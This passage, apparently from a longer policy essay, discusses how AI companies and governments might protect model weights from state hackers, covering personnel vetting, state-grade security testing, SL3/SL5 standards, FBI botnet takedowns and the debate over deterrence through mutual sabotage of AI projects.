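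A company vetting a candidate can check references and criminal records, but not what an intelligence agency knows about that person's foreign contacts. Full government clearance could cover those contacts, but it is slow and would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies depend on. A company could require clearance only for the 20 or so people who can approve copies of the weights, and restrict everyone else to narrow interfaces.

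**Testing by state-grade teams.** A commercial red team can imitate a criminal group quite well, but it lacks a state's stock of zero-days, access to telecoms networks and experience of recruiting agents. A government team has these, but may not want to use a valuable exploit where the company's monitoring could record it. The company can avoid this problem by giving the testers the access the exploit would have given them, such as control of one administrator's computer, and seeing how far they get.

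The dispute over the Financial Times report would be easier to settle if SL3 had requirements that an auditor could check, so RAND's work on an SL3 standard is useful. The draft SL5 standard covers the top level, but a company that wants to improve step by step also needs agreed requirements for the levels below it. NIST's draft SP 800-239 starts from the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. Only a government can make such requirements compulsory, and doing so would solve the problem of one company slowing down alone. Anthropic also thinks that outside bodies should judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

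Government help has its own risks. The NSA and the CIA lost large collections of secrets through insiders, so advice from an intelligence agency does not guarantee security. A badly written standard could also make companies spend their time on paperwork instead of the few controls that matter most.

Firms in smaller countries face a harder choice. A company in Seoul or Paris may get good advice from its own government, but that government's intelligence service probably knows less about threats than the American one. If the firm asks the United States for threat intelligence or a security test, it shows a possible attacker its weaknesses in detail. It could instead share a testing team with firms in several friendly countries, or give foreign testers access only to a copy of the system without the real weights.

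### Disrupting hackers before they attack

Some strategists think defence alone can't stop an adversary that keeps trying, and that governments must also act against the attackers themselves. The best-known version of this view is Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett's *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). They argue that a threat to retaliate deters very little hacking, because states are always in contact through connected networks and most hacking falls far below the level that would justify a war. They add that a state that waits for each attack leaves the initiative to its opponent.

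Their alternative is persistent engagement, a strategy of continuous operations that expose hackers' tools, disrupt their servers and keep them busy with their own security. US Cyber Command adopted the idea in 2018. The command also sends teams to search allied countries' networks for intruders, as it did in Ukraine before the invasion. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect this repeated contact to lead rivals to develop unwritten limits that keep the competition below armed conflict.

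Disruption appeals to small defenders because someone else reduces the number or quality of attacks. Suppose it forces a hacking service to spend a fifth of its staff time rebuilding servers and replacing tools. With a fifth fewer attempts, the seven independent layers in the earlier example would fail 16% of the time instead of 20%, which is a small gain. The effect on the quality of attacks could be larger. Storm-0558, the group behind the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, became easier to identify after someone disrupted its servers.

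Jason Healey, in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019), worries that each side will see the other's operations as aggression and respond with more of its own. Max Smeets points out that hackers often use servers in friendly countries, so an American operation against them can damage an ally's network or its intelligence work. The results since 2018 are inconclusive. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon both spent years in American networks while Cyber Command was following this strategy, but nobody knows how many other campaigns the strategy prevented.

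The effects of disruption are easier to see in botnet removals, because the government announces them and security companies watch what happens next. A botnet is a network of infected devices, often old home and office routers, that hackers send their traffic through to hide its origin. With a court's permission, the FBI can send commands that delete the malware without first asking each device's owner.

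| Botnet and its user | Removal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| KV Botnet, used by China's Volt Typhoon | The FBI cleaned hundreds of American routers. The Justice Department announced it in January 2024 | In November 2024 SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding, and had infected about 30% of the visible routers of two old Cisco models in 37 days |
| Moobot, used by Russian military intelligence | The FBI cleaned hundreds of routers. The Justice Department announced it in February 2024 | Trend Micro reported that the group moved some of the remaining devices to new servers |
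| Raptor Train, used by China's Flax Typhoon | The FBI took over its servers and disabled the malware on a network of more than 200,000 devices worldwide in September 2024 | The operators tried to move the network and then abandoned it, according to the FBI's director |

Two of these three botnets came back at least partly. The routers were still old and often no longer received security updates, and an owner could undo some of the FBI's protection by restarting a cleaned router. Removing a botnet works like a reset in the FlipIt game. If hackers need two months to rebuild a botnet and the FBI removes it once a year, they can use it for ten months of the year. Keeping them out for longer requires replacing the routers or removing the botnet much more often.

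Losing a botnet also doesn't affect the attacking group's zero-days, its staff or the access it already has. An AI company benefits most if the investigators share the addresses and methods they find, because its staff can then search their own logs for signs of the same group. Removing the botnet just before a planned theft might delay the thief by some weeks, but the government would have to know about the plan.

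### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on threats to AI projects. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt once led Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI if it could prevent it. A state that saw a rival attempting this would first spy on the project and then sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each side expects this response, each should hold back from seeking dominance.

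They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists. They suggest that states make it more stable by making clear how they would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed. A nuclear state can retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, when it may not know how close the project is to success or whether an attack on one data centre would stop it. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question the doctrine in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

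Stuxnet partly supports the doubters, since by Slayton's estimate it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. A state that expected AI to bring it lasting dominance probably wouldn't give up because of a threatened three-month delay. But the best open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a three-month delay could matter a great deal in a close race. Sabotage might also be easier to repeat against a training run than against centrifuges, since an attacker can reach much of the system through software.

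Even if the threat of sabotage works, it does little to prevent theft. A country that steals a finished model can skip the huge training run and use the model on far fewer chips, in ordinary buildings that a rival may never find, which leaves little to sabotage. The threat might even make theft more attractive by raising the risk of building a leading model openly.

Hardening also conflicts with deterrence by mutual sabotage, which requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable. An AI company that isolates its training cluster and watches for altered code makes sabotage harder. If only one side managed this, the other might attack before the protection was complete. Governments could reduce that danger by letting rivals verify some of what happens in their largest data centres, but the inspectors must not learn how to steal the weights.

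Persistent engagement and threats of sabotage are mostly options for governments that already have large cyber forces. The United States can use them on behalf of its AI companies. A smaller state can join an ally's operations or help remove a botnet, but it can hardly threaten a great power's data centres, and its firms have to assume that the great power's cyber service will keep trying to break in.
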